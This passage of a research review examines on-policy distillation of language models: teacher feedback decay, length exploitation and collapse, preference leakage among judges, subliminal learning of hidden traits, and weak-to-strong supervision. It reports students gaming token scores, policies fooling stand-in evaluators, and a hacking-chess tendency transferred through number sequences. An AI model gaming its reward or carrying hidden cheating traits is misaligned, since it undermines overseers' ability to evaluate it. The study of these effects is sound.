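| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% to 63.1% | 40.5% to 48.8% |

Two of the students improved even though they started above the small model's final level. The Qwen students improved although their overlap with the small model stayed fairly low, so compatibility seems to matter less when the student learns from a change than when it imitates a whole policy. The researchers compared settings on the same two competitions, which may have inflated the gains slightly.

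The small model is used to save compute, not to stand in for a human supervisor. Reinforcement learning for 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours on the 7-billion-parameter one. The transfer added about 4 hours on a quarter as many GPUs. For most of the checkpoints tested, training the small model and then transferring also produced a better 7-billion-parameter model than direct reinforcement learning did in a similar time. After only 300 steps, the small model had less improvement to transfer.

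A higher reward did not always mean a better student. If the student starts producing text to which both versions of the small model assign very low probability, the ratio between those probabilities can be large but meaningless. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the penalty during training and limit rollouts to about 2,000 tokens, because the signal becomes less reliable later in an answer.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a similar idea. It adds the difference between a better and a worse small model to the student's own base model. The resulting teacher has the new skill but remains close to the student.

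### Fine-tuning on the teacher's text first

When student and teacher start far apart, a developer can first fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using 200,000 answers from Qwen3-4B, and then distilled on-policy with about 30,000 other prompts. This student had higher overlap with the teacher at the start of the on-policy stage, trained more steadily and ended with better scores than one that skipped the fine-tuning. It also trained on far more data, which may explain part of its lead.

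Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect fine-tuning before distillation to help. It makes the teacher's preferred tokens likely enough for the student to write them, and token scores can then adjust their probabilities. But in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, fine-tuning first did not help in either of the two settings tested. R1-Distill-1.5B, learning from R1-Distill-7B, reached 40.2% with it and 42.7% without it. Qwen3-1.7B, learning from Qwen3-4B, reached 22.6% with it and 22.7% without it.

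The choice of student may explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues started from a base model, which had not yet learned the format and style of the teacher's answers. Both students in the unsuccessful tests had already been post-trained, one of them on the same teacher data as the larger model. Fine-tuning probably helps with a mismatch in format or style, but it seems to do little when the teacher is merely larger than the student.

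Zhang and colleagues switch to forward KL at prefixes with low coverage, which can correct some of the remaining mismatches. Compared with the sampled-token method, this raised average mathematics scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points and coding scores by 2.9 to 3.4 points. It added less than 7% to the time per training step.

### Prompts matched to the teacher's training

Reinforcement learning trains a teacher on particular problems in a particular format. Li and colleagues kept the same problems but replaced their usual instructions with those used to train JustRL-1.5B, which ask for the final answer in a box. The student then closed about 85% of the gap, up from about 80%.

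The researchers also compared problems from the GRPO teacher's training with other mathematics problems, after removing near-duplicates. The teacher's training problems gave better results, although the student and teacher shared fewer tokens throughout. The student put more of its probability on those shared tokens, so their number was again a misleading measure. The student's entropy also fell sharply, which leaves less variety for later training, so the researchers recommend mixing in problems that the teacher has not seen.

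## How teacher feedback degrades on text the student wrote

Even a well-chosen teacher gives less useful feedback as the student's answer gets longer. In on-policy distillation, feedback matters most after the student makes a mistake, but the teacher's probabilities are least reliable there because the teacher was trained on little text that contains such mistakes.

### Letting the teacher take over

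In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation*, Li and colleagues measured this decline. They sampled a student's answers to 2,000 mathematics prompts and kept those longer than 16,000 tokens. They cut each answer off at several points and let the teacher finish it. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's when it continued its own answer. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was 0.02.

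Answers this long probably come mostly from problems the student found hard, so the decline may be slower in ordinary answers. The test also measures whether the teacher can rescue an answer, not whether its token scores are accurate. Still, if the teacher can hardly improve on the student's continuation, its feedback at that point is of little use.

Li and colleagues also trained R1-Distill-1.5B with JustRL-1.5B as its teacher, using six different limits on answer length. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. Limits of 500 and 1,000 gave the student too few scored tokens, and results levelled off or fell at 10,000 and 15,000. The final tests allowed answers of up to 31,744 tokens, so what the student learned from short answers carried over to longer ones.

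With the 15,000-token limit, training became unstable, starting at the end of the student's answers. The student's entropy rose there first, and over the following steps the rise spread towards the beginning. The teacher's entropy followed a similar pattern. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that unfamiliar text makes the teacher's scores noisier, which then destabilises the student.

### When the teacher becomes less certain

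Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, call this decline supervision fidelity decay. They tracked the probability the teacher gave to its most likely next token. With R1-Distill-1.5B as the student and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family as the teacher, this probability fell as the student's text grew longer, and so did the accuracy of the teacher's continuations. The probability stayed much higher on text the teacher had written itself, so length alone does not explain the fall.

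In one set of training runs, results improved as the length limit rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000 and fell at 39,000. The best limit seems to depend on the models.

A teacher that is uncertain about the next token gives weak guidance. Suppose the teacher gives four tokens a probability of 0.25 each, and the student gives them 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The student's top token scores −1.03 and each of the others +0.92, whether or not the top token is right. These scores would make the student less confident in its top token, which fits the rising entropy that Li and colleagues found at the end of long answers. The example seems to contradict Liu, Lou and colleagues, who argue that such a signal reinforces the student's existing habits.

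Liu, Lou and colleagues respond by adding a reward for tokens that keep the teacher confident. Where the student is uncertain, their program takes the student's most likely next tokens and checks how confident the teacher would be one step after each. For a 7-billion-parameter student, this added 2.57 points on average over six mathematics and coding tests, and 4.92 points on AIME 2026 with answers of up to 39,000 tokens. However, a teacher can be very confident about repetitive text, so its confidence does not always indicate a good answer.

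### When teacher and student agree on a mistake

A teacher can also be confidently wrong. *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from number theory. The problem states that 3⁴⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,000. The student is about to state the order of 3, the smallest positive exponent that gives this remainder. The correct value is 100, but the student gives a probability of 0.52 to "4", the first digit of 400. The teacher gives "4" a probability of 0.60, so the token score is +0.14 and training reinforces the mistake.

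The researchers then compared a valid next step with an invalid one at 200 points in students' solutions. The teacher preferred the invalid step at 54 of them. The student's own next step had been wrong at 60 points, and of these, the teacher preferred the invalid step at 49 and the student did at 56. A teacher that prefers a wrong step can still discourage it if the student prefers it even more strongly. But the teacher favored the valid step at only 11 of the 60 points where the student needed correction.

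Luo, Li and colleagues try to make the teacher's feedback depend more on the problem. They compute the teacher's token probabilities a second time with one condition of the problem hidden, and favour tokens that are more likely when the condition is visible. This reduced the number of invalid preferences from 54 to 32, while hiding random text of the same length reduced it only to 51.

When the teacher and student both assign high probability to a mistake, their divergence is low and training changes little. Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found long stretches of low reverse KL in more than 60% of the rollouts they sampled for *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*. To test whether tokens in these stretches were useful, they identified the main directions in which training had changed the student's weights, then measured how much of the gradient from each part of a rollout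 lay in those directions. The share was largest before the first such stretch, much smaller within it, and still small afterwards, even where the divergence rose again.

The test's design partly favours early tokens, because tokens with large disagreements contribute most to the weight changes. It also does not show that the low-KL text was wrong, since two models that agree on correct reasoning have low KL too.

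Jiang and colleagues explain why even a perfect teacher would struggle to give useful feedback after the student makes a mistake. Suppose the teacher's most likely next token is "Wait", which would begin a correction. A loss over the whole vocabulary can make the student more likely to write "Wait" there. But the rollout continues with the mistake, so "Wait" may again be the teacher's most likely token at the next position. The student is then repeatedly trained to begin a correction, but it can get scores for the rest of the correction only in later rollouts, once it has started to write "Wait" itself.

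### Gains followed by collapse

Some students improve at first and then produce answers that are far too long or too short. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (July 2026) calls this length exploitation. In one form, the student pads a bad answer with filler. If the answer has 500 tokens with scores that add up to −50, the average is −0.1, and adding 1,500 filler tokens that score zero raises it to −0.025. In the other form, the student writes a safe opening, such as "We are given the problem", and stops before the difficult part. Both forms occurred in the experiments, and in both the average score rose while accuracy fell.

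Diluting bad scores with filler can't fully explain the padding. Each token gets only its own score, so no token is rewarded for raising the answer's average. Dividing the loss by the answer's length weakens the penalty on each bad token, but something must also make the filler more likely.

In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) identified the high scores of repeated tokens as a probable cause. They distilled three pairs of models on mathematics, and all three students collapsed. Within about 30 steps, nearly all training answers hit the length limit, and the share with long repetitive endings rose from almost zero to between 30% and 60%. Accuracy on new problems dropped at the same time. Repetitive text is easy to predict, and the teacher's probability for it rose more than the student's. After the collapse, repeated tokens made up about 30% of the text, and their average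 score was four to nine times that of other tokens, so each update made further repetition more likely.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a successful run with a collapsed one. The table gives results on three years of AIME problems.

| Model | Correct | Reached the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B before training | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
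| After distillation from JustRL-1.5B | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| After distillation from Qwen3-4B | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, the second teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

The loss fell as smoothly in the collapsed run as in the successful one, but the token scores showed signs of the problem even before training. When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by average score, the answers that JustRL-1.5B scored highest were more often right and tended to be shorter. The answers that Qwen3-4B scored highest were long, repetitive and almost never right, although Qwen3-4B hardly ever writes such text itself. A developer could run this check before starting a full training run.

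Cui and colleagues explain both gains and collapse by the same process, in which training makes the student write more of the answers that the teacher already scores highly. In the successful run, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The comparison slightly favours the original student, which got up to 1,024 attempts at problems it had missed, while the trained student got 256. Qwen found that distillation raised the chance of a right answer among 64 samples. That is consistent with Cui and colleagues' result, because a rare solution may take more than 64 attempts to appear.

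*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) confirms that mismatched end-of-text markers can also cause runaway length. Such a mismatch may have contributed to the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, since Zhang and colleagues found one when they distilled into the same model. An answer that never ends also avoids the bad score for a mismatched marker, which would help it rank highly. Larger students can have this problem too. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got worse during distillation as its answers grew rapidly longer.

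### In what sense reverse KL is "unhackable"

Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence means behaviour that is probable under the teacher. This holds for whole answers. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would get stuck in a loop no more often than the teacher does. A reward model offers no such guarantee, because an absurd answer may score highest.

The collapsed student in Cui and colleagues' experiment was far from matching its teacher. It reached the length limit in 99.4% of answers and the teacher in 2.1%. That difference alone puts a lower bound on the reverse KL between their whole answers:

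$$0.994 \log\frac{0.994}{0.021} + 0.006 \log\frac{0.006}{0.979} \approx 3.8$$

However, developers usually monitor the average divergence per token. Over this student's average output of about 8,160 tokens, a divergence of 3.8 comes to less than 0.0005 per token. The true divergence was probably larger, but the calculation shows that a student can have a very low average per token and still almost never finish an answer.

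The collapse results are therefore consistent with the literal claim, but they show that a student can hack its token scores, raising them without getting better. A teacher may almost never start a loop but continue an existing one with near certainty, and the standard update does not penalise the earlier tokens that led into the loop.

### What the remedies change

The proposed remedies change the size of the scores, alter the teacher's preferences, or alter the text the student trains on. The table gives each method's gain in average accuracy over ordinary on-policy distillation. The models and tests differ, so the gains cannot be used to rank the methods.

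| Remedy | What it changes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping extreme scores (*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*) | Size of the scores | 0.5 and 1.4 |
| Compressing scores (*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*) | Size of the scores | 2.3 and 0.1 |
| Comparing predictions with a condition hidden (Luo, Li and colleagues) | The teacher's preferences | 1.6 and 2.0 |
| Ending rollouts after lasting agreement (Xin and colleagues) | Length of the rollouts | 0.8 |
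| Ignoring answers that reach the length limit (Cui and colleagues) | Which answers count | 0.5 to 3.1 |
| Having the teacher rewrite answers (Jiang and colleagues) | The prefixes | 1.6 and 2.1 |

Clipping and compression are the cheapest, because they need no extra text or computation by the teacher. Compression replaces a score *s* with

$$\text{sign}(s)\,\log(1+|s|)$$

Compression changes a score of −10.8 to −2.47 but hardly changes −0.1. Clipping sets every score beyond a limit to that limit, so it loses the order among extreme scores. For each of these two methods, the table gives the figure for a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher first, then the figure for a 4-billion-parameter one. Compression helped more than clipping with the smaller teacher but less with the larger one, perhaps because the larger teacher's extreme scores contained more errors. The researchers claim in one version of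 the abstract that these methods eliminate length exploitation, but the modest gains better fit the claim in another version that they alleviate it.

Shorter rollouts also save computation. Xin and colleagues' method ends a rollout when its divergence stays below a threshold for several consecutive windows of tokens, and adjusts the threshold during training. The average rollout shrank from 1,480 tokens to 596, and accuracy rose from 30.27% to 31.08%, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 2.66%. The method also did better than stopping at random or after 1,024 tokens, so the choice of stopping point seems to matter as well as the length.

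Filtering can discard most of the data. In Cui and colleagues' run with Qwen3-4B as the teacher, only about 10% of answers remained after filtering, yet average accuracy rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. Fine-tuning the student first gave 16.4%, though that student had learned from much more data. Luo, Chuang and colleagues keep all the answers but add complete reference solutions to each batch and a penalty for moving away from a reference model. They report an average improvement of 7.2%.

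Rewriting is the only remedy in the table that removes a mistake from the prefix. Jiang and colleagues compared it with other methods on five mathematics tests:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.4 | 33.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 25.3 | 35.8 |
| With clipping | 25.7 | 36.0 |
| With only the most likely tokens | 26.2 | 35.8 |
| With rewritten answers | 26.9 | 37.9 |
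| GRPO | 26.1 | 37.1 |

Clipping made little difference here, which supports the argument that changing the scores leaves a bad prefix in place. But GRPO also beat ordinary distillation and scored less than a point below rewriting. Rewriting requires the teacher to generate an extra answer for every rollout, although the rewritten answers are often shorter, which makes the training step faster. It is also less on-policy, because the student trains on prefixes that the teacher wrote.

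Adding a reward for correct final answers, as Xiaomi does, gives training a signal that doesn't depend on the teacher's probabilities, but the two signals need to be balanced. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), the gradient from the reward was about 13,000 times as large as the teacher's for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic word problems, so the teacher's push toward brief, structured answers had almost no effect. The model wrote longer answers, repeatedly checking the same result, and its average reward fell to 0.072. When the researchers rescaled the two gradients to a similar size and limited the teacher's influence where it conflicted with the reward, the average reward reached 0.822.

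A reward for correct answers also does little to help a student that has already collapsed. If every problem were equally hard, a student with an accuracy of 5.4% would get all eight answers in a GRPO group wrong 64% of the time, and the reward would provide no signal for those groups.

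## What students acquire from teachers and judges besides skill

Even when distillation raises a student's scores, the student can pick up its teacher's style, writing habits that related judges score highly, and traits that are never mentioned in its training text. It may not acquire the teacher's safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests.

### Style

In 2023, the developers of open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna tried to match ChatGPT by fine-tuning on a proprietary model's answers, a practice that *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) calls model imitation. The resulting models copied tone better than accuracy. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024) summarises the finding by saying that they benefited somewhat from the proprietary answers but still lagged in factuality and problem solving.

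Distillation of reasoning has changed this for mathematics. The students that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers did well on AIME 2024, which is scored on the final number, so a confident tone doesn't help. They probably did well because a reasoning model's answers include the intermediate steps, and a student that imitates them practises the whole procedure. Facts are harder to acquire this way, because a student can learn only those stated in its training texts. The 2023 finding may therefore still hold for factual knowledge, which competition mathematics hardly tests.

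Students also copy their teachers' style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of one model, each on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Given a student's answer, a small classifier correctly identified the student's teacher 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

### Preferences

Preference leakage occurs when a judge inflates a student's scores because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. It differs from self-preference, in which a judge favours its own text.

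Li and colleagues had each of the three teachers answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, starting from the pretrained versions so that no earlier distillation could interfere. Then they compared the students in pairs, with the teachers as judges. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of teacher *i*. The preference leakage score for two teachers simplifies to

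$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-W_{ij}}{W_{ii}+W_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-W_{ji}}{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. The table shows averages over two sets of test prompts.

| Teachers that also judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
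| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 23.6% corresponds to win rates of about 62% and 38%, which is enough to reverse a ranking. But every large score involves Gemini. If there are no ties, both halves of the formula measure the same disagreement between the two judges, so the score cannot show which judge is biased. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 seem to give similar judgments, and replacing one with the other would not remove a bias they share.

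The bias shrinks as the judge becomes less closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other recent models from the same two families, and to 2.8% when they were older models from those families. The score stayed at about 20% when the teacher was a student of the judge.

AI preference labels passed on much less of the bias than AI-written answers did. In one test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the student on human-written answers, then trained it with DPO on pairs of its own answers labelled by GPT-4o or Gemini. The score was only 5.2%. The labels only rank answers that the student already writes, so they carry little of the labelling model's style. This strengthens the suspicion that using GPT-4 as the judge favoured fine-tuning over AI feedback in the comparison by Sharma and colleagues. Li and colleagues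 did not test reinforcement learning against a judge, which gives a policy far more opportunity to learn which traits the judge rewards.

Much of the bias comes from surface features. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style without changing their content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so the bias does not seem to depend on recognition. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

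Correcting the judge is possible but needs human labels. On a set of human-labelled comparisons, GPT-4 wrongly favoured students related to it 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured their opponents. Calibrating its scores on a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points. Warning the judge in its prompt did not help. Neither did paraphrasing the answers, which is hard to reconcile with the rewriting result.

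### Hidden traits

A student can also acquire a trait from text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
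3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student, which has the same weights as the teacher but never sees the prompt about cats, is fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

Some students answered "cat" much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only for a few animals in an open Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) notes that the same procedure can also pass on misaligned behaviour.

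Their theoretical argument assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, which gives it the trait. On any text, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how strongly each output depends on each weight. A small gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights in proportion to $J^\top J\Delta$, and

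$$\Delta^\top \big(J^\top J\,\Delta\big) = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, Δ, whatever the text is about. If Δ was a small gradient step towards the trait, then to a first approximation, imitating the teacher cannot weaken the trait in the student.

In a toy example, the teacher and student are copies of a model with two weights, both initially zero. The trait depends only on the second weight, which training raises to 1 in the teacher. The output on number sequences is the first weight plus half the second, so the teacher's output is 0.5. When the student is trained to match that output, gradient descent moves its two weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and they reach 0.4 and 0.2. The student has acquired a fifth of the teacher's trait by training only on number sequences.

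If the student starts from different weights, the guarantee does not apply, though transfer could still happen. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The argument also applies only loosely to the cat experiment, because that teacher got its trait from a prompt rather than a change in its weights.

### How robust subliminal learning is

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, a Qwen student named wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it.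 The untrained model named wolves in 8.9%.

Transfer does not require LoRA in every model, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They also compared pairs of Pythia models that shared their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, both or neither. The table shows how often a student trained on the biased teacher's numbers became more likely to name the animal than every control student, and by how much those students exceeded their matched controls.

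| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain of those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, but it is usually far weaker without them. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the students worse at modelling ordinary text.

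In these small models, the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. The researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in another model family. In earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

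Skills and conditional behaviour can also transfer from teacher to student, at least when both models have the same origin. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a text, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on number sequences from this teacher answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names.

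The most worrying result in *Beyond Owls* is that students can learn to cheat from number sequences. When a teacher that always tried to hack a chess program wrote the sequences, students trained on them tried to hack it in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. Students trained on numbers from ordinary or randomly altered teachers did so in at most 7.3%. These experiments show that such transfer is possible, but not that it is common, because the results depended heavily on the training set-up.

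### Hidden traits in on-policy distillation

The experiments described so far all train the student on text the teacher wrote. Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation. They fine-tuned a teacher on documents that presented one animal, such as the bear, as people's favourite. The student continued ordinary passages, and a program removed any text that mentioned the animal or related words. The teacher then supplied its probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and training minimised the reverse KL.

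The preference transferred whether or not the models shared starting weights, data order or pretraining data. It also transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Unlike in the number experiments, sharing an origin did not consistently help transfer.

This seems to happen because much of the signal is visible in the teacher's probabilities. A teacher can raise the probability of "bear" at a position where the student wrote something else, and a loss over the whole vocabulary includes that probability. In a related test, the researchers used forward KL over only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded 43 tokens that spell the names of ten animals. Transfer dropped sharply, though some remained when teacher and student were the same model. Filtering the student's text therefore does little if the teacher's probabilities still reflect the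 preference.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise describes the full distribution as a richer channel for such transfer than sampled tokens. The sampled-token method scores "bear" only when the student writes it, and the filter would remove that text. Transfer may be weaker with this method, but the experiment by Tang and colleagues does not show whether it is. Developers who merge specialists trained from the student's own starting point meet the condition of Cloud and colleagues' argument, so a specialist's unwanted habits could pass to the student along with its skill.

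Testing the teacher for the trait is not a sufficient safeguard. In the on-policy experiments, teachers whose documents stated the preference at the start were about as biased as those whose documents stated it at the end, but passed on much less of the bias. A student may also acquire a trait different from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a related trait sometimes transferred more strongly than the teacher's own.

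Some proposed remedies limit the transfer during training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports suppressing a tendency to answer in French while keeping much of the intended gain in school mathematics. Developers often do not know which trait to look for, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method that does not require them to.

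### Safeguards

A student can acquire a teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. Training text that contains only helpful answers to permitted requests does not show the student when to refuse. Some safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, are separate programs that the student would not copy by imitating the teacher. Subliminal learning could in principle pass on a tendency to refuse, but an outside developer's student rarely has the same starting weights as the teacher.

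OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, applies this concern to cybersecurity. Skills learned from harmless coding and defensive work can also help an attacker. In an internal study, OpenAI trained copies of one pretrained model on a teacher's work in these fields. One copy learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see. The other also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning.

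After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually performed better on cybersecurity tests. Further reinforcement learning narrowed its advantage. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that it still led at higher inference budgets, but OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that it led only at the largest amount of compute tested and that the other student did better with less compute.

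OpenAI concludes that hiding the exact reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capability. The mixed result after reinforcement learning supports this only in part, since a student can apparently make up some of the difference through its own practice. OpenAI also did the study internally and has a commercial interest in the question. The study compared capability rather than refusals, and the students learned off-policy from fixed texts, so the results offer little evidence about on-policy distillation.

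Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat unauthorised distillation by competitors as a breach of their terms. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation from closed models as a standard industry technique that has long been a grey area.

A developer that distils its own model can reduce the loss of refusal behaviour by including dangerous requests among the prompts. In on-policy distillation, the teacher then scores the student's answers to those requests, so the student learns the teacher's tendency to refuse them.

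## Experiments in which a model stands in for a human or a supervisor

Many experiments on AI feedback are simulations. A large model takes the place of the human, a smaller model serves as the imperfect supervisor, and researchers train a third model on the smaller one's feedback. For example, Gao and colleagues used a reward model's scores as the measure of true quality, and Liu and colleagues treated gpt-oss-120b's grades as correct.

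Simulation makes true quality measurable, because a program can ask a model about every answer at every checkpoint. It is also cheap. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers about $300 for 1,000 comparisons, while simulated annotators cost $6. But a simulation supports conclusions about people only under certain premises:

- The stand-in ranks answers as people would.
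- The supervisor's errors resemble those of a real supervisor.
- The policy does not learn to fool the stand-in.
- The student has not already learned the answers from similar data.

### Simulated annotators

AlpacaFarm is a simulator for comparing training methods. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 examples and had it write pairs of answers to 10,000 other instructions. Crowdworkers and language models separately labelled these pairs, and the researchers used several methods to train policies on each set of labels. Language models judged the policies trained on model labels, and people judged those trained on human labels. The table shows how often the judges preferred each policy's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

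| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on such best answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples, no preferences | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting point (10,000 examples) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answer of each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The methods ranked in almost the same order in both columns. The rank correlation was 0.98 with four outside models included, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, and 0.94 without them. For the six remaining models, 0.94 means that two adjacent models swapped places.

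The sizes of the gains carried over less well. PPO beat the starting point by 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with people. Fine-tuning on the best answers gained 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people, which is within the margin of error.

The simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 65% of pairs, and a fourth human matched it on 66%. A single GPT-4 prompt reached 68% but simulated human annotators less well because it was too consistent. Dubois and colleagues therefore combined 13 annotators, built from different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the training labels at random.

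Policies trained with human labels or the noisy simulated ones improved and then got worse as training continued. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, policies never got worse, and taking the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than PPO. A developer relying on the GPT-4 labels would have trained for too long and picked the wrong method.

Random noise in a reward does not by itself make quality fall. Noisy labels probably brought the fall back because a reward model fitted to only 10,000 noisy pairs turns some of the noise into fixed errors. It then overrates the same kind of answer every time, and a policy can learn to exploit that.

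The noisy simulated labels were the most realistic, but training on them produced a worse policy than training on GPT-4's consistent labels. In comparisons judged by people, the policy trained on noisy labels won 43%, slightly below the starting point's 44%. The policy trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, and the one trained on human labels won 55%.

AlpacaFarm is good evidence, within limits, that models can rank training methods roughly as people do. The instructions were short and simple, every trained policy started from LLaMA 7B, and the researchers kept only crowdworkers whose labels matched the researchers' own more than 70% of the time. The simulated annotators also came from models much stronger than the policy, which is impossible when the policy is the strongest model available.

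### When the policy fools the stand-in

In a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues, the gold evaluator's score defines true quality, so a policy cannot get a high score for bad output. This becomes a problem when researchers apply the result to people, who may not like what the evaluator scores highly. For example, few users would want the refusals that gpt-oss-120b graded so highly.

AlpacaFarm has a milder version of the problem. PPO more than doubled the average length of answers, and both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer ones. Some of their agreement may therefore reflect a shared bias towards length rather than similar judgements of quality. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this difficulty, but they don't test the judgements for which developers need human preferences.

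### A weak model supervising a stronger one

AlpacaFarm's annotators were stronger than the model they assessed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied the opposite case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a small model to supervise a large one.

The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
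2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that always gave the same answers as its supervisor would score 0.

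The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The researchers tested them on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, chess puzzles in which the model must find the best move, and the human preference data used for ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Best change tried |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the largest gap |
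| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size helped, especially for large students |
| Preference data | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Fine-tuning on the answers first, without the preferences, added 0.1 to 0.2 |

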